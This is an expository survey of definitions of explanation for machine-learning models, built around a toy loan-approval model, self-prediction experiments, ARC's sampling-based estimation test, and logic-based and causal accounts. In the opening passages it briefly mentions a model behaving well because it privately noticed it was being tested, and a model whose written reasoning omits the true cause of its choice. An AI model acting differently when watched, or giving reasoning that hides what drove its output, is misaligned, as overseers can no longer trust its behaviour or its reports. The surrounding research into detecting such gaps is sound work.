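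Nobody needs a tool to find out whether an edit to the prompt matters, because anyone who can run the model can test this directly, and an investigation costs about $2. Developers want such tools for questions they can't otherwise answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues defend their test as a proxy, arguing that if a tool can't find a cause that an experiment can confirm, that is a reason to distrust it where no experiment is possible. This seems right, although a tool could conceivably do better on hidden states than on causes visible in the prompt.

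### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They showed two models their own conversations, asked whether a certain edit would change their behaviour, and trained them on the measured results. On new cases, the two models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

The training also helped with planted hints, although it had not included any. In one test, users stated their opinion before asking who was at fault in a dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always claimed that the opinion had changed its answer. Afterwards, it claimed this for 82% of the answers that the opinion had changed and 9% of those that it hadn't. The training data came from varied real behaviour, which may be why the improvement spread further than it did for Hase and Potts.

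Models trained on facts about themselves may learn to predict their own behavior without using any special access to their internal workings. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same facts about Qwen, and then both on the same facts about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Earlier experiments with planted hints gave conflicting results on whether models have such an advantage. Mayne and colleagues found a small one, but in explanations by models that had not been trained on facts about themselves.

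Free-form explanations did worse than yes/no predictions. The untrained models' explanations of their unusual behaviour did not help observers. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often false. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped, but they asked for simple classifications of tabular records, not accounts of odd behaviour in long conversations.

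A model's written reasoning can also omit the cause. In one CHIVE case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed a test that doesn't depend on persuading an observer. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of estimating a model's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The motive is to account for rare disasters. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a trillion, that input counts toward the average, but an ordinary number of random runs will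 almost certainly miss it.

The loan model shows how structure can help. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the approval rate is 3/8. An auditor who estimates it from 100 random applicants will typically be off by about five percentage points. But someone who knows that approval requires a high income and at least one of two independent advantages can calculate 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 without running the model.

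ARC's principle applies this idea to any model M with parameters θ. It conjectures that there is always an explanation π, no longer than roughly the size of the model, that allows an estimator G to match sampling. For a tolerance ε, G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random runs. The variable c is a randomly chosen context, which ARC added because in its first version an "explanation" could pass by just containing the answer, such as "3/8". With contexts, the estimator might have to give the approval rate for applicants without a guarantor (1/4) or with one (1/2). For a model with many possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be too long to qualify.

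The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the model's structure. Otherwise, sampling would pass. Suppose a model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose default estimate is 0 would answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structure connects the tested inputs to the others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", as one of its researchers acknowledged again in a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The post offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Until someone defines the term precisely, distinguishing explanation from measurement relies on ARC's judgement.

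The numerical part of the test is precise, and ARC has passed it in a limited setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks whose parameters are random numbers. Its method estimates the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the previous one, until it reaches the output. In networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, its error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. It could also estimate probabilities 100 times too small for a comparable number of samples to detect, with a typical error below 30%. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

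Having a clear way to fail seems to have been useful, or what Carnap would have called fruitful. Without two technical adjustments, the method's error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the team found the details that made the method work only because it had set out to beat sampling.

But a random network has learned nothing, so there is little in it to explain. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks, and the team says in the later ARC post that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of learned structure. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but nobody has yet applied it to a realistic trained model.

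It would also define something the applicant can't use. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and possibly as incomprehensible, since an algorithm will read them. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to be able to verify an explanation. Outsiders can check the resulting estimate against samples when the event is common, but not when it is so rare that sampling fails, which is where ARC most wants to use the method. The proxy argument for CHIVE also applies here, because the main reason to trust the method on cases people can't check is its success on cases they can.

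### Usefulness for decisions

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by what people can do with it. It defines research as actionable if its insights inform decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or deciding when to trust it. Research is more actionable the more exactly it specifies the action and the more evidence there is that the action works.

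An explanation can also fail this test. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to carry out the proposed action and compare it with simpler methods. They cite a benchmark on controlling the behaviour of language models, in which plain instructions and further training often beat methods based on interpretability. Such comparisons matter because a correct insight may not be worth the work needed to obtain it.

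Usefulness is a problem as part of a definition of explanation, though, because a wrong explanation can be useful and a correct one may not be. Suppose the bank gives the applicant the half-true rule, and she pays off her debt and gets the loan. The explanation led to a successful action, although it was wrong about guarantors. A correct account of a model, meanwhile, may change no decision because the model turns out to work as everyone hoped. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that exploratory work without applications is worthless, and they present actionability as a standard for research, not as a definition of explanation. It is better to keep actionability out of the definition and treat truth and usefulness as separate questions, since the applicant has reason to ask both.

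### When a good predictor explains nothing

Prediction tests an explanation's truth more directly than usefulness does, but passing that test isn't enough. If the bank trains a second network to copy the first exactly and gives it to the observer, the observer can predict every decision but understands no more than before, because the copy is also opaque. To exclude this case, a test has to limit the length of the explanation or the help that the observer may use, for example by requiring a person to make the predictions without a computer.

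Some errors in an explanation also have no effect on its predictions about outputs. The clerk who still read column E as "guarantor" would have predicted every decision correctly while misdescribing the applicants. Similarly, the claim that the program first computes "low debt or a guarantor" leads to the same predictions whether or not the program contains that step. Testing what the terms refer to requires comparing them with the actual applicants, and testing claims about internal steps requires intervening on those steps, ideally with a control such as a network with random weights.

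A correct explanation may also fail to improve an observer's predictions. An observer who already knows the loan rule gains nothing from reading it. In the CHIVE tests, strong observers could often guess the effect of an edit from the conversation, which left less for any explanation to add. A score of zero can mean that the explanation is false, that it is true but redundant, or that the observer didn't know how to use it.

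The procedure should therefore record errors in the explanation separately from gains in the observer's predictions. Suppose the bank states that, for applicants without a guarantor, its model approves exactly those with a high income and low debt. An auditor can draw cases from that group, run the model and count how often the rule predicts the wrong decision. Even one error shows that the rule is false as stated. If there are no errors but the observer's predictions did not improve, the rule was correct but the observer already knew it.

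## Definitions from logic: sufficient and contrastive reasons

Definitions from logic require an explanation to hold for every possible input, which excludes rare errors that random checks can miss. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision.

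### What each definition requires

Let v be the input we want to explain and F the set of all possible inputs. A set of features S is sufficient for the decision f(v) if

for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

The set of all features always passes this test, because only v itself matches v on every feature. The definition therefore also requires that no proper subset of S passes. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls such a minimal set an abductive explanation.

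To find a sufficient reason for the rejection of the applicant (1, 0, 0), we can start with all three features and try to drop them one at a time.

1. If income may vary, the possible inputs are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The model rejects both, so we can drop income.
2. If debt may vary as well, (1, 1, 0) becomes possible. The model approves it, so debt has to stay.
3. If the guarantor may vary instead of debt, (1, 0, 1) becomes possible. The model approves it, so the guarantor has to stay too.

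This leaves {D = 0, G = 0}, meaning high debt and no guarantor. This is the only sufficient reason, because any set without debt allows (1, 1, 0) and any set without the guarantor allows (1, 0, 1). The bank's earlier answer, which also cited her high income, fails because it isn't minimal.

A set of features C is a contrastive explanation if

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside C, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

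and no smaller part of C has this property. The applicant has two contrastive explanations, {D} and {G}. Changing both features would also bring approval, but {D, G} isn't minimal.

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are both informative in the sense used earlier. Someone who learns that {D = 0, G = 0} is a sufficient reason for the applicant's rejection can narrow the 128 decision tables that reject her to 36. Learning instead that {D} and {G} are the only contrastive explanations for her rejection narrows the 128 tables to 16.

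### Why the two kinds must overlap

A sufficient reason S and a contrastive explanation C for the same decision must share at least one feature. Changing only features in C can flip the decision. If S and C had no feature in common, such a change would leave every feature in S as it was, and the decision could not flip because S guarantees it.

Conversely, any set of features that overlaps with every contrastive explanation guarantees the decision. If it did not, some input would match v on the whole set and still get a different decision. The features on which that input differs from v would then contain a contrastive explanation that does not overlap with the set, which is again a contradiction.

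The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets. Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults.

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
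| (1, 0, 0) | reject | {D, G} | {D}, {G} |
| (0, 0, 0) | reject | {I}, {D, G} | {I, D}, {I, G} |
| (1, 1, 1) | approve | {I, D}, {I, G} | {I}, {D, G} |

The second row shows why one sufficient reason may not be enough. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant (0, 0, 0) that her low income guaranteed the rejection. But if she then raised only her income, her record would become (1, 0, 0) and the model would reject her again. The bank could also have cited her high debt and lack of a guarantor, so the definition lets it choose which reason to give. If it had to list all the contrastive explanations, it would have no such choice, and anyone could work out the sufficient reasons from the list.

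The duality also has a practical use. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting contrastive examples and computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient reason.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also shows that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so the two definitions agree on which features are irrelevant to a decision. For the applicant (1, 0, 0), income is irrelevant, but its Shapley value was +5/24 when the reference set contained all eight rows. A non-zero attribution therefore does not show that a feature is relevant in this sense.

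### Reasons that usually hold

An exact guarantee may require a long list of features, and a shorter reason that usually holds might be more useful. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace the guarantee with a probability. For a set of features S, their probability of sufficiency is

P(f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S)

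The user has to choose the distribution of x, which Watson and colleagues call the context. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the applicant's values give these results.

| Values held fixed | Matching inputs | Inputs the model rejects | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| D = 0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| I = 1, D = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| D = 0, G = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

High debt alone is therefore sufficient for rejection with probability 3/4. Its probability of necessity, the share of rejected inputs that have high debt, is 3/5.

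Under the relaxed definition, holding more features fixed can lower the probability, whereas it can never undo an exact guarantee. For example, adding her high income to her high debt lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. A search that drops features one at a time can therefore return more features than necessary. Suppose we require a probability of at least 0.7 and try to drop debt, then the guarantor, then income. We end up with {D, G}, although {D} would have been enough. A relaxed sufficient reason also need not share a feature with every contrastive explanation. {D} passes at 0.7 but has no feature in common with the contrastive explanation {G}. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) pairs relaxed sufficient reasons with relaxed contrastive explanations, which are sets of features whose change alters the class with more than a given probability.

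The probability also depends on who applies, even if the model stays the same. If half of the applicants with high debt have a high income and, independently, only one in ten has a guarantor, high debt leads to rejection with probability 0.95.

Watson and colleagues show that the value v(S) of a group of features in a Shapley calculation is the group's probability of sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to that probability. Reporting the groups whose probability passes a chosen threshold avoids this averaging, so the applicant can see which combinations of features led to the rejection.

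### What it costs to find one

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can list all contrastive explanations for a decision tree in time polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree, which is not true of sufficient reasons. Explanations are harder to compute for neural networks and ensembles of trees. Researchers translate these models into logical or arithmetic constraints and use a solver to check whether each feature can be dropped. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially.

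Computing sufficient and contrastive explanations is now practical for models trained on ordinary tables of data. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explained 3,755 predictions on a laptop, using 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. For ensembles of 50 small trees per class, a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average and a contrastive explanation 0.8 seconds. For neural networks with 24 hidden units, each took less than a quarter of a second.

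Explaining image classifiers takes much longer. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured the time needed to explain how networks classified handwritten digits.

| Network | Non-linear units (approximate) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 20 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 48 seconds |
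| Three-layer convolutional network | 25,000 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 230,000 | 74 minutes |

For the two convolutional networks, the solver had a limit of 60 seconds per query. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort pixels into three groups: those that provably don't matter, those for which the solver found a change that flips the decision, and those it could not settle. For the largest network, the explanation covered 457 of the image's 784 pixels on average, of which 249 were unsettled. A person can learn little from a set that large. The pixels in the second group were more useful, and in one example they pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

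These results also rely on a much smaller reference set. Each pixel's value could change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proofs don't cover images in which any pixel changes by more than that.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by computing bounds that are certain to contain the network's true outputs. If the decision cannot change within the bounds, it cannot change in the network either. But loose bounds can make an irrelevant feature look necessary. On a traffic-sign classifier, the method found explanations with 322 features on average in 7 seconds, while an exact method took 185 seconds and returned 338. The exact method's sets were larger even though they were minimal, because a set is minimal when no single feature can be removed from it, and a smaller set with different features may still exist. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what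 they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) predicts that these methods will become more widely applicable as network verification tools improve. For now, De Palma and colleagues put the time needed at about an hour per image for networks that have tens of millions of parameters and were specially trained to be easy to verify. Large language models have many billions of parameters and aren't trained this way.

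### Counterfactuals that cover more than one case

A contrastive explanation shows that some change to certain features can flip the decision, but not what else must stay the same. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues fills this gap with conjunctive counterfactual explanations. Each has three parts:

- the change C, a set of features that take new values;
- the witness w, an input that differs from v only in C and gets a different decision;
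- the support K, a set of features that must keep their original values.

Together they must satisfy

for all x in F: if x matches w on C and v on K, then f(x) ≠ f(v)

For the applicant, C could be {D}, with the witness (1, 1, 0) and the support {I}. In plain language, the explanation is "With low debt, and as long as your income stays high, the model will approve you with or without a guarantor." The support is the condition that the applicant in the earlier example overlooked when she sold her flat to pay off her debt and lost the rental income. She could not learn from this explanation that the sale would lower her income, but she could learn that the approval depends on her income staying high.

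Ignatiev and colleagues compute these explanations by combining the two older kinds. They take the contrastive explanation {D} and its witness (1, 1, 0), then look for a sufficient reason for the witness's approval that includes debt. That reason is {I, D}, and removing debt leaves the support {I}. They prove that such a reason always exists.

They compared this approach with one based on the work of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in all the closest situations where its condition holds. For the applicant, the closest approved inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which gives the explanation "low debt or a guarantor". This explanation covers every closest approved input, but producing it requires listing them all. For the tree ensembles, the list contained up to 17,697 inputs, and the computation did not finish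 within five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. Computing a conjunctive explanation took 2.1 seconds on average and never exceeded the time limit.

How much these explanations guarantee depends on the model. For the tree ensembles, explanations changed two features and kept eight fixed on average, and 58% of the features were free to vary. For the neural networks, they changed two and kept about 21 fixed on average. In 22% of the network cases, no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the witness and added nothing to an ordinary counterfactual. Choosing the witness more carefully reduced this share to 12%.

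### Axioms for counterfactual explainers

We can list the properties we want and check which explainers have them, instead of proposing another kind of explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) does this with nine axioms for explainers that return sets of feature values.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every question gets at least one explanation. |
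| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the input has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by all inputs with that decision. |
| Sceptical validity | Every input that differs from the original in exactly the explanation's values gets a different decision. |
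| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the input lacks. |
| Strong validity | Every input with the explanation's values gets a different decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting the explanation's values into the original input changes the decision. |

Their impossibility theorem states that no explainer can satisfy all the axioms in any of these seven sets:

1. success, non-triviality and coreness;
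2. success, feasibility and sceptical validity;
3. success, novelty and strong validity;
4. success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty;
5. success, feasibility and weak validity;
6. success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility;
7. success, non-triviality, equivalence and novelty.

The loan model is enough to prove the last case, because it rejects both applicants (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), who differ in every feature.

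1. By success, the first applicant gets an explanation, E.
2. By equivalence, the other applicant gets E too.
3. By novelty, E contains none of the first applicant's values, so it cannot include I = 1, D = 0 or G = 0.
4. By novelty again, it contains none of the other applicant's values, which excludes I = 0, D = 1 and G = 1.
5. No values are left, so E is empty, and non-triviality forbids that.

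A bank therefore cannot give all rejected applicants the same explanation and also tell each of them only about values they lack.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that every combination of axioms has an explainer that satisfies it, unless this theorem or a few simple implications between the axioms rule it out. They then identify five families of explainers. Their "sufficient reasons" are values that would prevent the decision, whereas the sufficient reasons defined above guarantee it.

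| Family | What it returns | For the applicant (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reasons | values that every input with this decision has | none |
| Local necessary reasons | values of the input for which every change to exactly those features alters the decision | {D = 0}, {G = 0}, {D = 0, G = 0} |
| Global sufficient reasons | values that rule out this decision for every input that has them | {I = 1, D = 1}, {I = 1, G = 1} and larger sets containing either |
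| Sceptical sufficient reasons | the same, but using only values the input lacks | none |
| Credulous sufficient reasons | values the input lacks that change the decision when put into it | {D = 1}, {G = 1}, {D = 1, G = 1} |

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods belong to the credulous family and differ mainly in how they measure the size of a change. This family can always produce an explanation if the model gives at least two different decisions. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that people would prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because these tend to be shorter and fewer. They base this on cognitive science research rather than on a user test of the five families.

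The Success axiom appears in all seven incompatible sets. An explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms, because it gives no explanation that could violate them.

 

Success is too strict as a general rule because sometimes nothing explains the contrast. But dropping it without a replacement would let a bank give no explanation whenever it liked. A better rule would require the explainer to return an explanation whenever one of the specified kind exists.

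The axioms also don't single out one correct definition. The five families give the applicant different answers, so the bank would still have to say which family it is using.

### How the logical definitions meet the four requirements

Sufficient and contrastive reasons are defined over an explicit reference set, which is the whole feature space F unless it is restricted. One objection is that F contains impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment. A single impossible case can force a sufficient reason to include an extra feature, or be the only case that makes a contrastive explanation valid.

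Defenders reply that we can add domain constraints, rules about which combinations of values can occur. The guarantee then has to hold only for inputs that obey them. Suppose nobody with high debt can find a guarantor. This constraint removes (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) from F, so high debt alone guarantees rejection, and the applicant's sufficient reason shrinks from {D = 0, G = 0} to {D = 0}. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several papers that develop this approach, including one that extracts the constraints from data.

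The reply works if the constraints are correct. But a rule extracted from data may exclude a combination that is rare but possible, and the guarantee would then fail for any real applicant who has it. The bank should therefore publish its constraints along with the explanation.

A sufficient reason specifies exactly which changes cannot affect the prediction, and a contrastive explanation specifies exactly which features can be changed to alter it. When features have more than two possible values, however, a contrastive explanation does not show which new value would alter the prediction. Amgoud and Cooper consider explanations without this information useless to people. Adding the witness, meaning the new feature values that alter the prediction, solves the problem.

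A proof can establish that a reason meets its definition, which is stronger evidence than any sample. One counterexample refutes a sufficient reason, and a single run of the model confirms that a witness for a contrastive reason gets a different decision. Confirming a sufficient reason is harder for outsiders, because they need the whole model and a solver that can complete the proof. They also need to check that the constraints given to the solver describe the model the bank uses.

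The definitions from logic assume grounding. After the bank replaced column G with E, the solver would return {D = 0, E = 0} with a valid proof, but the proof would not show that the third column no longer meant "guarantor". A proof about the model also cannot show that a feature matters in the world, since a suppressor variable can belong to a sufficient reason without being associated with the target.

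## Definitions from causal models

The definitions from logic let any feature change while the others stay the same, and they do not account for what the recipient already knows. In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that accounts for both how variables influence one another and what the recipient knows.

### Causes in a structural model

A structural causal model describes a system by variables and equations. A context is one complete setting of the factors outside the model. Given a context, the equations determine the value of every variable. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation. This can affect the variables that depend on it, but not its own causes. In the loan model, the context fixes I, D and G, so there are eight contexts, one for each row of the table. A single equation gives the decision.

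The obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have been different without it, can fail. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, she would fail the check, and if her credit were good, the bank would still reject her without checking it. Neither change alone brings approval, so the test doesn't identify her gender as the cause, even though her credit clearly played no part. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check. If we then change only her gender, the bank approves her.

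Halpern's current definition of a cause generalises this step. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if

1. X = x and the outcome both hold there;
2. for some other values x′ and some set W of other variables, setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome;
3. no smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.

The set W is the witness. In Alice's case it contains one variable, whether she failed a check. In the loan model the witness can always be empty, because I, D and G don't influence one another.

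### Halpern and Pearl's conditions

Let K be the set of contexts that the person asking considers possible (this K is unrelated to the support of a conjunctive counterfactual). The definition below comes from Halpern's 2016 book, as restated in *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025). X = x explains an outcome relative to K if it meets the first four conditions, and the explanation is non-trivial if it also meets the fifth.

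1. **Sufficiency:** in every context in K, setting X to x produces the outcome.
2. **Cause:** in every context in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, at least one of the values in X = x is part of an actual cause.
3. **Minimality:** no smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2.
4. **Possibility:** X = x and the outcome both hold in some context in K.
5. **News:** in some context in K, the outcome holds but X = x does not.

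Suppose someone knows the bank's rule but nothing about the applicant, so that K contains all eight cases. The explanation of the rejection is then D = 0 and G = 0, meaning high debt and no guarantor.

| Condition | Check for D = 0 and G = 0 |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | With these values the model rejects, whether income is high or low. |
| Cause | In (1, 0, 0), high debt is a cause by itself. In (0, 0, 0), low income and high debt together are a cause, since changing both brings approval and changing either alone does not. High debt is part of a cause in both cases. |
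| Minimality | High debt alone does not suffice in (1, 0, 1), and the lack of a guarantor alone does not suffice in (1, 1, 0). |
| Possibility | K contains (1, 0, 0). |
| News | The model also rejects (0, 1, 1), so the rejection alone does not reveal the debt or the missing guarantor. |

The original version in Halpern and Pearl (2005), *Causes and Explanations*, required the outcome to hold in every case in K, because the person already knows it happened. K therefore cannot contain all eight cases under this version, but the explanation is the same if K contains only the five rejected ones.

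"The applicant's income is low" also meets all five conditions, although her income is high. Halpern and Pearl chose not to require that an explanation be true of the actual case. A bank would have to add this requirement, which they say is easy to do.

### What the recipient already knows

The explanation changes with K even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

| What the person knows besides the rule | Cases in K | Explanation true of the applicant |
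|---|---|---|
| nothing | all eight | D = 0 and G = 0 |
| she has no guarantor | the four with G = 0 | D = 0 |
| her income is high | the four with I = 1 | D = 0 and G = 0, but trivial |
| her whole record | (1, 0, 0) only | D = 0, or G = 0, both trivial |

In the second row, high debt is enough because the model rejects everyone who has high debt and no guarantor. The person also learns something from this explanation, because K contains the rejected case (0, 1, 0), in which debt is low. In the third row, the person could work out the explanation from the rejection, since (1, 0, 0) is the only high-income case that the model rejects.

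The applicant knows her whole record but not the bank's rule. Halpern and Pearl allow K to contain several causal models, and an explanation can then include a statement about the model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos and needs to hear how asbestos is connected to lung cancer. But even in this extended version, the news condition requires the cited facts to be unknown, so taken literally it still leaves the applicant without an explanation. One remedy is to add a variable for the bank's rule, so that "this bank requires low debt or a guarantor" can itself be the explanation.

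When K contains all eight cases, the answer is the same as the sufficient reason from logic. This is because, as Chockler and Halpern (2024) prove in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, the cause condition follows from the definition's other conditions whenever no input influences another, every combination of inputs is possible, and some combination changes the outcome.

The condition does matter when K leaves some combinations out. Suppose someone knows that all low-income applicants have guarantors and no high-income ones do. In each of the four remaining cases, high debt would guarantee rejection. But in (0, 0, 1) the low income caused the rejection and the debt made no difference, so high debt alone is not an explanation. The condition also matters when variables influence one another. At Alice's bank, bad credit guarantees rejection, so it is a sufficient reason, but it isn't an explanation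 because it did not contribute to Alice's rejection.

For image classifiers, K usually describes a range of images rather than anyone's knowledge. Chockler and Halpern consider the output "no tumour" for a brain scan. Few people have tumours, so if K covers the general population, the classifier outputs "no tumour" for nearly every scan that shares a single pixel with the original, and that pixel can look like an excellent explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest restricting K to scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, or to changes in the most suspicious regions.

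*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) drops K and requires sufficiency only in a single context. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) brings back a set of contexts, made by masking parts of one image. It also shows why one context may be too few. A small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt.

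### Explanations to act on

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that someone who wants to act on an explanation needs a causal model of the world as well as the machine-learning model. His example is a bank that approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000, where savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

He distinguishes three senses in which some values can suffice for an approval.

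| Kind of sufficiency | The values guarantee approval... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | if nobody interferes with any other variable | income 50,000 and deposit 25,000 |
| Direct | whatever values the other variables take | savings 45,001 |
| Strong, along a network N | if nobody interferes with the variables in N | income 50,000 and deposit 25,000, with savings in N |

An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough. But an applicant who hears only that her income and deposit suffice might spend 20,000 of the savings. The total would fall to 150,000, and the bank would reject her.

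Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as a pair consisting of the values X = x and the network N that people must not interfere with. If the person has those values, it is an actual sufficient explanation. A counterfactual explanation joins two sufficient explanations, in which the actual values x lead to one outcome and the alternative values x′ lead to another, while some variables W keep their actual values and nobody interferes with N.

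Suppose the bank rejects someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, of which 2,500 was the initial deposit. If her savings stay fixed, she needs an income of just over 100,000. If they grow with her income, just over 85,000 is enough. Beckers would give her the lower figure and tell her that it assumes the deposit stays at 2,500 and she doesn't touch the savings. The conjunctive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues also list what must stay fixed, but they do not represent how one feature influences another.

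These distinctions disappear if no input influences another. Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency then coincide. A counterfactual explanation is also the same whether the other inputs are held fixed or allowed to respond. This holds in the loan model if income, debt and guarantors are independent, but not if paying off the debt lowers the applicant's income, as it did when she sold her flat. Many methods for advising applicants assume independence, which Beckers considers rarely true.

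A sufficient explanation can also be a bad guide to action. If a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers and they save the building, then the fire, given working sprinklers, suffices for the building to survive, but starting a fire would be a bad way to protect it. Beckers calls a value an actual cause only if it belongs to a good sufficient explanation (one with no redundant parts) and the alternative value would not have made that explanation better. The absence of a fire would have explained the building's survival better because it would not have relied on the sprinklers, so the fire is not an actual cause.

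Beckers also applies actual causation to fairness. In his example, Billy vetoes every job candidate who is religious and Cindy vetoes every candidate who is not, so nobody gets the job. Under a common test, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the candidate's religion been different. The process passes this test because every candidate is rejected either way. On Beckers's definition, a religious candidate's religion caused the rejection through Billy's veto, so the process is unfair. Halpern's definition gives the same result if we hold fixed that Cindy did not veto this candidate. The example is therefore a good argument for using actual causes in fairness tests, but it doesn't favour Beckers's definition over Halpern's.

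The two definitions do disagree elsewhere, and so do many others. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) counts seven definitions of actual causation in seven papers by Andreas and Günther alone. They had sorted these definitions into three supposedly competing types, and he shows that their latest definition fits all three. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a universal mathematical definition has been elusive, and some researchers now argue for several. Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation can be used with a different definition of cause, but what counts as an explanation could then change.

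### Counterfactuals without equations

Halpern and Pass remove the need for equations altogether. Their definition works with any model that assigns truth values to counterfactuals, including the structures that Stalnaker and Lewis used, in which a set of possible states comes with an ordering of how close they are to one another. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that

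if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false

and no weaker statement than A would do. C plays the part of the witness. Halpern and Pass translate the conditions for explanation in the same way, with K as a set of states. They prove that in causal models the new definition returns the same explanations as the old one, provided C only lists the values of variables.

One advantage of the new definition is that it also allows the past to differ. An intervention on debt leaves the causes of the debt unchanged, but in the closest state where the applicant has low debt, she might never have taken out a mortgage. Including the relevant facts in C excludes such changes.

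The restriction on C is essential because, as Halpern and Pass warn, the definition becomes trivial if C can be any disjunction. Suppose the rejected applicant applied on a Tuesday, and let C be "she applied on a Tuesday or the bank approved her". C is true because she applied on a Tuesday. If she had not applied on a Tuesday and C were still true, the bank would have approved her. The definition would then count the day of the week as a cause of the rejection, along with everything else that is true of her.

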